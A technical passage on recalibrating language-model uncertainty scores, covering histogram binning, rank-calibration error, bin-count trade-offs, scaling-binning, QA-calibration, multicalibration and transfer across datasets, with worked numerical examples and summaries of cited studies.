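On TriviaQA with Rouge-L, binning reduced the error from 0.050 to 0.028 at a temperature of 0.5, from 0.059 to 0.026 at 1.0, and from 0.104 to 0.028 at 1.5. The final errors were similar even though the error at 1.5 started roughly twice as high as the others, which suggests that binning removed most of the real reversals and left mainly sampling noise.

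The large improvement under METEOR is somewhat suspect. METEOR gives reduced scores to perfect one-word answers, which are probably common at the low-uncertainty end of TriviaQA. Recalibration fits whatever correctness score is used, including its flaws, so binning may have learned to give these answers less confidence.

The "before" values match those in the main results table, which come from the full datasets, but the "after" values come from only the test half. Smaller samples tend to raise the empirical RCE, so this difference probably makes the table understate the improvement.

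Resampling could have the opposite effect and make the reported error too low. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiments on bootstrap samples but don't say whether they resampled before or after splitting the data. If they resampled first, about 39% of the test answers would also appear in the calibration half, so the averages in the two halves would agree more closely than they would for new answers.

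Huang and colleagues also don't say how many bins they used for recalibration, though they give 20 for measuring the RCE. If they used 20 for both, the improvement must come from swapping bins, because the empirical RCE already averages over 20 bins before recalibration. If they used far fewer for recalibration, part of the improvement could come from merging bins.

They didn't try binning on the worst-calibrated measures, such as eccentricity and verbalized confidence. They also didn't report the AUROC or the resolution of the binned scores, or test isotonic regression, which they had ruled out on theoretical grounds. Even after binning, semantic entropy on Meadow had a slightly higher error under Rouge-L (0.063) than NLL had without recalibration (0.056).

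### Why some error remains

Binning puts two bins in the wrong order when the calibration answers happen to favour the worse one. Suppose each bin holds $m$ calibration answers with independent grades between 0 and 1, and the true averages differ by $d$. The difference between the observed averages is a sum of $2m$ independent terms, each of which can vary by at most $1/m$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such sums, then gives

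$$P(\text{wrong order})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2d^2}{2m\,(1/m)^2}\right)=\exp(-m\,d^2).$$

Dividing half of TriviaQA into 20 bins gives $m\approx 283$ calibration answers per bin. For a gap of $d=0.1$, the bound is then $e^{-2.83}$, or about 6%. Meadow has only 25 calibration answers per bin, so its bound for the same gap is $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%. These bounds cover the worst case. For right-or-wrong grades with averages near 50%, the actual probabilities are about 1% for TriviaQA and 24% for Meadow.

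Meadow did have the highest remaining error of the four datasets under every grade. But size isn't the only factor, since Natural Questions has about a third as many questions as SQuAD and a lower remaining error. This would make sense if correctness varied less with semantic entropy on SQuAD, because the exponent depends on $d^2$.

Noise in the test half also adds to the measured error. Even if the map ordered every bin correctly, some of the 20 test averages would be out of order by chance. The published values include both sources of noise, so the true RCE of the binned scores may be lower.

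Binning can also damage a measure that was already rank-calibrated. Suppose the four levels had averages of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which are in the right order. With ten calibration answers per level, binning would swap at least one pair of neighbouring levels in about 30% of splits, raising the RCE above 0. With 100 answers per level, this would happen in well under 1% of splits. Isotonic regression is safer here because it merges neighbours that seem to be in the wrong order instead of swapping them.

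In the extreme case, a continuous score carries no information about correctness, so its true correctness curve is flat. The 20 calibration averages still almost always differ slightly, so binning ranks the bins at random, and the RCE of the new score is $(1-1/20)/2=0.475$. More data brings every average closer to the truth, which shrinks the ECE towards zero, but it doesn't lower the RCE unless averages happen to tie exactly. The guarantee of an RCE of 0 therefore applies to the true averages but not to estimates of them, however precise.

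A low empirical RCE on separate test answers is therefore somewhat informative. A useless score divided into 20 bins would have an RCE of about 0.35 on average, so an RCE of 0.026 shows that the differences between bins are real, though not necessarily large.

### How many bins to use

More bins preserve more of the original detail, but each holds fewer answers, and neighbouring bins are closer together. Suppose expected correctness falls evenly by 0.6 from the most certain answer to the least certain. With $n$ calibration answers and $B$ bins, $m=n/B$ and neighbouring averages differ by $d=0.6/B$, so the exponent in the bound is

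$$m\,d^2=\frac{0.36\,n}{B^3}.$$

The table gives the bound on the probability that one pair of neighbouring bins is in the wrong order. For this curve, binning discards a fraction $1/B^2$ of the resolution.

| Bins | TriviaQA ($n=5{,}661$) | Meadow ($n=500$) | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 5 | below 0.1% | 24% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 59% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 84% | 1% |
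| 20 | 78% | 98% | 0.25% |

All the bins have at least a 95% chance of being in the right order if the bounds for neighbouring pairs add up to less than 5%. This allows seven bins on TriviaQA and three on Meadow. A normal approximation, which is less cautious, allows one more in each case. Doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many graded answers, because the number of bins is cubed in the formula.

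That is a strict standard. With 20 bins, neighbours differ by only 0.03 in expected correctness, and swapping two of them adds just 0.005 to the RCE. Few decisions would suffer. A more practical aim is to minimise the squared error on new answers, which depends on both the detail lost inside the bins and the noise in the averages:

$$\frac{0.6^2}{12B^2}+\frac{\sigma^2 B}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the grades within a bin. With $\sigma^2=0.2$, the minimum is at about 12 bins for TriviaQA and five for Meadow.

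All these figures assume a curve that falls evenly. If the curve has a reversal narrower than a bin, the bin hides it, as two bins did with the four-level measure. The curve's shape is usually unknown in advance, so it makes sense to try several numbers of bins and compare the Brier scores, or squared errors, on answers not used for the fit.

Manggala and colleagues treat the number of answers per bin as the key setting and suggest a minimum of about 50. That is a small number for ordering bins reliably, because at $m=50$ the bound falls to 5% only when two bins differ by at least 0.24.

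### Calibration guarantees and scaling-binning

Histogram binning comes with guarantees for calibration that assume nothing about how scores and grades are distributed. Manggala and colleagues prove one for a version that bins each group of similar questions separately. A simple form for a single group, with fixed cut points, follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every bin's average is within

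$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. For 20 bins and $\alpha=0.05$, this is 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.37 on Meadow.

A guarantee of this kind limits the calibration error, but two bins whose true averages differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ can still end up in the wrong order.

Scaling-binning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the noise by first fitting a curve to the grades with a method such as Platt scaling. It then sorts the answers into bins by their fitted confidence and replaces each confidence with the average fitted value in its bin. It uses the grades only to fit the curve. Fitted values in the same bin are nearly equal, so their average varies little. If they run evenly from 0.9 to 0.3 over 20 bins, those in one bin differ by at most 0.03, and an average of 25 of them has a standard error below 0.002. The average of 25 right-or-wrong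 grades can have a standard error as high as 0.1.

Every graded answer helps to fit the same curve, so the amount of data needed for a given precision hardly grows with the number of bins. But the guarantee is relative to the best curve of the chosen shape. If no such curve fits the data well, more data won't remove the remaining error.

One reason to bin a continuous score is that its calibration is hard to assess, as Manggala and colleagues point out, citing Kumar and colleagues. A binned score takes only a few values, so one can check each value against the fraction of right answers among the answers given that value.

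Scaling-binning averages the values of a fitted S-shaped curve within bins. This makes it more precise but prevents it from correcting a reversal, which is a serious limitation for rank-calibration. The curve keeps the order of the scores, and averaging keeps the order of the bins. On the four-level measure, Platt scaling gives confidences of 0.83, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.35. With four bins, these values do not change and the RCE stays at 0.125. With two bins, merging brings the RCE to 0, with the same loss of resolution as before and an ECE of about 0.06.

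Manggala and colleagues use scaling for groups with too few answers to bin separately. They fit the curves hierarchically, so that each small group's curve also uses information from the other groups, and prove a distribution-free guarantee for this version too.

### Binning in long answers

The strongest recent evidence about binning concerns long answers, and it is less favourable. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six kinds of generated problem. Each problem has exactly one correct output, such as the product of two matrices, the return value of a program, or a list of all the words of a given category in a passage. Software can grade every matrix entry or listed word by exact comparison, which rules out the grading errors that complicate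 the 2024 results.

One study computed several confidence scores from the token probabilities of each unit and compared three ways of mapping them to values between 0 and 1: linear rescaling, an S-shaped curve, and binning with 5, 10 or 100 bins. It fitted each map separately for every combination of model, task and prompting method, then tested the maps on units not used for fitting.

Binning gave the lowest ECE for both single units and whole lines, but it worsened the AUROC. The other two maps keep the order of the scores, except for ties at the ends of the linear scale, so they could hardly have affected the AUROC.

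Binning could have raised the AUROC by correcting reversals, as it did for the four-level measure. The type of bin probably explains much of the difference. Amit and colleagues divided the range of scores into bins of equal width, whereas Huang and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers. Token-probability scores tend to cluster at the confident end. For example, if the log-probabilities of the units run from 0 down to −50, but 90% of both the right and the wrong units lie between 0 and −5, then ten bins of equal width give that 90% the same confidence. At least 81% of right-wrong pairs are then tied, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.595, however good the original score was.

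Using 100 bins reduces the ties but leaves some bins with very few units. The matrix multiplication task has 863 target entries, so even a fit that used all of them would average fewer than nine per bin. With so few, the order of neighbouring bins is close to random. Amit and colleagues don't separate the effects of ties and noise, and they didn't test bins with equal numbers of units. With 20 such bins, only about one pair of units in 20 would be tied, so ties should do much less damage.

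Amit and colleagues did not compute the RCE, and a fall in AUROC doesn't mean that the RCE rose. For example, grouping the four-level measure into two bins lowered its AUROC from 0.708 to 0.604 but reduced its RCE to 0. Using the original score to break ties within each bin would recover much of the lost AUROC, but it would also bring back any reversals that the bins had merged.

Binning improved calibration more toward the end of an answer than at the beginning. Without recalibration, the ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. With binning, the error was high at first, then dropped quickly and stayed low. A likely reason is that models were more accurate early in an answer, so a single average per bin, fitted to units from every position, would be too low for the first few units.

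### Methods aimed at rank-calibration itself

Histogram binning dates from 2001 and was designed for ordinary calibration. Huang and colleagues leave measures with guaranteed rank-calibration to future work. A University of Oxford student project proposal, *Rank-Calibrating Large Language Models (LLMs) for Improved Uncertainty Estimation*, also treats this as an open problem, along with finding better ways to rank-calibrate existing measures by methods such as binning. The proposal reports no results.

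The calibration bound above gives a limited guarantee. If we sort the bins by their averages and merge any neighbours in this list whose averages differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the remaining groups are in the right order. A score that gives each group its own value then has a true RCE of 0 on new answers of the same kind. If correctness on TriviaQA falls evenly by 0.6, four bins have averages about 0.15 apart, and $2\varepsilon$ is 0.085, so all four would almost always stay separate. On Meadow with 20 bins, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.73, so practically all the bins would merge into a constant score, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless for ranking answers.

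## Recalibration across different kinds of questions

Huang and colleagues fitted and tested each of their binned maps on questions from a single dataset. They note that the method "concerns a specific benchmark" and leave measures that apply across benchmarks to future work. A deployed system receives many kinds of questions, in proportions that change over time, and a measure that orders each kind correctly can still order the mixture incorrectly.

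### Correct order within each kind, wrong order overall

Suppose half of the questions are about a supplied passage and half are trivia. The passage questions have an uncertainty of 2 or 4, equally often, and the trivia questions have 1 or 3.

| Level $u$ | Kind | $\text{reg}(u)$ | $P(U\le u)$ | $P(\text{reg}(U)\ge\text{reg}(u))$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trivia | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
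| 2 | reading | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | trivia | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | reading | 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As uncertainty rises, correctness falls from 0.95 to 0.85 for reading questions and from 0.70 to 0.40 for trivia, so the RCE is 0 for each kind. For the mixture it is 0.375, as high as for a four-level score unrelated to correctness, because a given level of uncertainty corresponds to a different rate of correctness for each kind. NLL could have this problem if reading questions had longer answers, because every extra token raises it.

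Mixing different kinds of questions could also explain the reversal in the original four-level measure, where the averages were 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. If levels 1 and 3 held only reading questions and levels 2 and 4 only trivia, the averages would be in order within each kind, and combining the two would create the reversal between levels 2 and 3.

Here each score level contains only one kind of question, so binning with one bin per level would correct the order. When two kinds of question share a level, a map that uses only the score must give both the same value, and that value depends on how common each kind was in the calibration split.

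### When new questions have a different mix

Suppose kind A has a correctness of 0.9 at the lower of two uncertainty levels and 0.8 at the higher one, while kind B has 0.5 and 0.1. Uncertainty again orders each kind correctly. But in the calibration split, 90% of the answers at the lower level are of kind B and 90% of those at the higher level are of kind A. The averages are then

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.5=0.54\quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73 .$$

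Histogram binning therefore gives the more uncertain answers the higher confidence. This is right for the calibration mixture, where those answers really are better on average, and wrong for each kind taken alone. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.)

If the system later receives only questions of kind A, with both levels equally common, recalibration raises the RCE from 0 to 0.5. If the system accepts only the better-rated half of the answers, accuracy on that half would drop from 90% to 80%. For kind B alone, it would drop from 50% to 10%.

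A strictly increasing map keeps the original order of the levels, whatever the calibration data. Platt scaling guarantees this only if its slope is forced to have the right sign. If the slope is unconstrained, the two fitted parameters would match both averages exactly and swap the levels, as binning does. Isotonic regression would merge the levels into a single value, so the order for kind A would be lost rather than reversed.

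Reordering scores can therefore do harm as well as good. A reversal in the calibration data may come from a fault in the measure or from the mix of questions, and the pooled averages look the same in both cases. Checking the order separately within each recognisable kind of question can distinguish the two.

### QA-calibration

A natural remedy is to fit a separate map to each kind. Manggala and colleagues formalise the goal as QA-calibration. A fixed rule assigns every question and answer to a group $s$, and a confidence measure $C$ is QA-calibrated if

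$$P(\text{right}\mid C=p,\ \text{group}=s)=p$$

for every confidence $p$ and every group. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. In one of their examples, four equally common pairs of question and answer all have a confidence of 0.8, and their chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the confidence is calibrated overall. But a user who only asks questions like the first two gets right answers 65% of the time, and a user interested in the other two gets them 95% of the time.

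QA-calibration also protects against a changing mix. Let $w_s$ be the share of group $s$ among the new answers with confidence $p$. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid C=p)=\sum_s w_s\,p=p ,$$

whatever the shares are. The score stays calibrated, and hence rank-calibrated, provided that the answers inside each group behave as before. In the example with kinds A and B, separate maps assign 0.9 and 0.8 to kind A and 0.5 and 0.1 to kind B, and the RCE is 0 for either kind alone and for any mixture.

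Calibration within groups works because it makes each group rank-calibrated and puts all groups on a common scale. Rank-calibration within each group would not be enough by itself, as the reading and trivia questions show.

The method, QA binning, has four steps:

1. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns each question with its answer into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. A k-d tree divides the vectors into groups. It splits the data on one coordinate, then splits each part on another, and continues to a chosen depth. This step needs no grades.
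3. Histogram binning runs separately in each group.
4. A new answer gets the value for its group and bin. If it falls outside all the groups, it gets the value from a map fitted to the whole calibration split.

The guarantee covers all groups and bins at once. With $N$ calibration answers and at least $b$ of them in each bin, the probability is at least $1-\alpha$ that every assigned confidence is within

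$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(2N/(b\alpha)\bigr)}{2(b-1)}}$$

of the true fraction of right answers. Imperfect grades add their own error to $\varepsilon$. It follows that any two confidences more than $2\varepsilon$ apart are in the right order, whether the answers belong to the same group or to different ones.

This takes a lot of graded answers. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers per bin with a calibration set of 1,000, 400 with 5,000, and 500 with 20,000. These sets allow three, 12 and 40 bins, respectively, shared among all the groups, so even the largest is enough for only eight groups of five bins each. With 50 answers per bin, their suggested minimum, and a set of 5,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.29 for $\alpha=0.05$, so the guarantee covers only confidences at least 0.58 apart.

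The theorem also assumes that no two raw scores are equal. Stated confidences often repeat, so the method breaks ties with tiny random numbers. As a result, some bins in a group may differ only by chance.

The version for small groups fits a curve in each group before binning. This method can't correct the order of wrongly ranked answers within a group if the curve's slope is positive, but it can still move one group's answers above another's.

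The methods were tested on confidence that Mistral and Gemma models stated in response to two prompts, and Llama 3.1 graded the answers. The table gives the range over the four combinations of model and prompt on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The QA-calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups.

| Method | QA-calibration error | Area under the accuracy-confidence curve |
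|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.532–0.639 | 0.249–0.269 |
| Histogram binning, one map | 0.352–0.392 | 0.132–0.183 |
| Platt scaling, one map | 0.201–0.258 | 0.122–0.190 |
| QA binning | 0.171–0.232 | 0.198–0.345 |
| QA binning after fitting a curve per group | 0.149–0.182 | 0.260–0.306 |

The last column averages the accuracy of the answers above a confidence threshold, over thresholds from 0 to 1. Manggala and colleagues interpret the higher values as a sign that their scores rank accurate answers higher. But Platt scaling, which normally leaves the ranking unchanged, lowered this statistic in all four cases, by about half in three of them. The statistic depends on the size of the confidences. If a model gives every answer 0.9 and a quarter are right, accuracy is 0.25 at most thresholds. If recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.25, no answers are above the higher thresholds.

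The high values for the group-wise methods suggest that they found some answers that deserved high confidence, but measuring how much the ranking improved would require AUROC or RCE. The tree depth chosen on separate data was never zero, which is better evidence that the groups matter, because a depth of zero would have put all answers in one group.

Sometimes the groups are obvious in advance, as with languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight model families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A single map would be wrong for most languages, so Zhou and colleagues fit one for each.

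Separate maps that keep the order of the scores can't solve the whole problem, because a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC within a language unchanged. In all eight families, AUROC was also lower outside English, by 0.06 to 0.16. Zhou and colleagues therefore change the score as well, taking confidence from the model's intermediate layers, which were often better calibrated for languages other than English.

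### Multicalibration

QA-calibration puts each answer in exactly one group, but categories can overlap. A question can be about mathematics and also require high-school knowledge. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), forming groups either by clustering the questions or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous.

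For a group $g$ and a confidence $p$, let

$$\Delta_{p,g}=P(\text{right}\mid C=p,\ g)-p .$$

The group's error is the average of $\Delta_{p,g}^2$ over its answers. If this error is zero for every group, answers are in the right order within and across groups. The practical guarantee only requires each group's error to be below $\alpha/P(g)$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the answers. With $\alpha=0.01$, the typical (root-mean-square) gap can be up to 0.1 over the whole dataset and up to 0.32 in a group that makes up a tenth of it. Individual levels may therefore be out of order, especially in small groups.

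The basic algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Round all confidences to a grid with steps of roughly $\alpha$.
2. Among all combinations of group and confidence level, find the one with the largest $\Delta_{p,g}^2$, weighted by its share of the answers.
3. Add $\Delta_{p,g}$ to the confidence of the answers in it, and round again.
4. Repeat until every group meets the limit.

Correcting one group can disturb an overlapping one, but the corrections lower the squared error enough that the process stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, or 400 when $\alpha=0.1$.

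On real data, many combinations of group and confidence level contain few answers, so the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by correcting all answers above or below a given confidence together, fitting a small curve instead of adding a constant, and stopping when the error on held-out answers no longer falls.

They assume a "modestly sized" calibration dataset, but getting the order right at every level would take a large one. At QA-calibration's figure of 300 answers per level, a group with ten equally common levels needs 3,000 graded answers. If that group contains 5% of the questions, the whole dataset needs 60,000. The guarantee also applies only to questions distributed like those in the calibration set.

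A much simpler option is to shift the log-odds of each group's confidences by a constant, so that the group's average confidence equals its accuracy. This requires estimating only one number per group, and if the groups don't overlap, it never changes the order inside a group. In the reading and trivia example, starting from the confidence $1-U/5$, the shifts change the reading confidences to 0.97 and 0.83 and the trivia confidences to 0.76 and 0.34, and the RCE falls from 0.375 to 0. In other examples, the order across groups may still be wrong, because the shifts only guarantee that each group's confidence is right on average.

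Detommaso and colleagues tested these methods on four models, starting from a score like P(True). The group errors below are simple averages over 16 MMLU topics, with groups formed by yes-or-no questions. The squared errors are for MMLU as a whole, with groups formed by clustering.

| Method | Uses groups | Average group error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | no | 0.091 | 0.305 |
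| Histogram binning | no | 0.032 | 0.230 |
| One S-shaped curve | no | 0.027 | 0.228 |
| One shift per group | yes | 0.027 | 0.224 |
| Basic multicalibration | yes | 0.041 | 0.252 |
| Multicalibration with less overfitting | yes | 0.023 | 0.225 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting one curve to all the answers. Basic multicalibration did worse than either method without groups, which fits the concern about overfitting. The improved version had the lowest error in 10 of the 16 topics, but ordinary histogram binning was best in four. Across the study's six datasets, using groups lowered the squared error by at most about 0.004 compared with the single curve. This difference includes any benefit from better ordering, so any reordering due to the groups probably didn't help much.

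The type of map may also matter less than the four-level example suggests. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) combined recalibration with local clustering of the examples, and found that replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03 and the Brier score by 0.01. If large reversals had been common in that data, binning should have had a clearer advantage in the Brier score.

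### Using a map on another dataset or model

None of these guarantees applies when the new questions differ from the old ones within the groups. Dey and colleagues tested Qwen on questions from the MATH dataset after fitting a map to its grades on GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the map did worse than no recalibration. An isotonic map fitted to 250 MATH grades did better than one fitted to 500 GSM8K grades.

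They also tried a group-wise map, using half of the old grades to grow a decision tree with at most eight groups and the other half to fit an isotonic map for each group. This was better than a single isotonic map in four of the six combinations of model and shift, but for Qwen on MATH it was again worse than no recalibration. Grouping helps when only the proportions of the groups change, but harder problems can lower accuracy at the same confidence within every group.

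PAIC, which fits a map to a probe's predictions for ungraded new questions, had a lower squared error than the group-wise map in all six combinations. Having some information about the new questions, even without grades, evidently helped more than dividing the old ones more finely.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted Platt and isotonic maps to confidence scores for mathematical answers and found that they "transfer asymmetrically across datasets and models". One possible reason is that datasets differ in their range of scores. A map fitted on confidences from 0.2 to 1 has graded answers to learn from over most of the scale, while a map fitted only on confidences above 0.9 has none near 0.5.

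These comparisons use squared error or ECE, so they mainly show whether confidence levels transfer, not how the ranking changes. A binned map ranks bins by their averages on the calibration data, so it is riskier when the mix of questions changes than a strictly increasing map, which preserves the original order.

Another approach is to train one predictor for many sources of answers instead of transferring a recalibration map between them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight combined sets of graded answers to predict whether answers from many language models are correct. The predictor reads the question and the answer, so it can distinguish between answers with the same confidence score.

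### Maps with several inputs

Extra inputs can include a group label, answer length, the entropy of the samples and the number of votes for an answer. With unlimited data, ranking answers by their expected correctness given all the inputs works at least as well as ranking them by any one input. It can also separate answers with the same score, which no function of that score alone can do. However, the extra inputs can add noise when data is limited.

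*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) measured the gain from combining uncertainty signals on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its main signal is a Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon entropy, computed over whole candidate answers that the decoding method already keeps. On the MATH500 dataset, this signal alone had an AUROC of 0.844, and a logistic regression that combined it with three other signals reached 0.878 on held-out questions. Adding the entropy to the other three signals raised AUROC in all eight settings tested, by between 0.001 and 0.023.

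Larger gains are possible when the single score is poor. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) trained classifiers on a profile of uncertainty as a model reasons. It reports an AUROC up to 59% higher than that of Self-Certainty, a score based on the token distributions. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, Self-Certainty's AUROC was at most about 0.63 in that case.

Combining signals sometimes adds nothing over using the best one alone. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a logistic regression to five signals, but uses a single signal instead whenever that has a higher AUROC on the validation data, as happens for some of its final scores. The rule is sensible, though a single signal may have the higher AUROC by chance if the validation set is small.

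*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that introduced rank-calibration, compares panels of language-model agents that vote on an answer, with the winning answer's share of the votes as the confidence. When agents answered GSM8K problems independently, the panel was right more often than the vote share suggested, because the wrong votes were scattered over different answers. When agents passed their answers along a chain on TruthfulQA, the panel was right less often than the vote share suggested, because agents could persuade each other of the same wrong answer. The same vote share therefore corresponded to a different chance of being right in each setting.

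| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0% | 0.728 |
| Platt scaling | 8.2% | 0.728 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7% | 0.717 |
| Scaling-binning | 7.0% | 0.726 |
| Boosted trees with several inputs | 10.6% | 0.712 |

The averages cover five benchmarks. Platt scaling did not change AUROC, consistent with the invariance proof, while isotonic regression and scaling-binning lowered it slightly. The boosted trees could use more information to reorder answers. They raised AUROC from 0.662 to 0.697 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but lowered it from 0.830 to 0.764 on GSM8K. The team's own method adds an input that targets the actual cause by comparing each panel with the same agents answering without communication. The team reports that this method separates right from wrong answers better across the five benchmarks.
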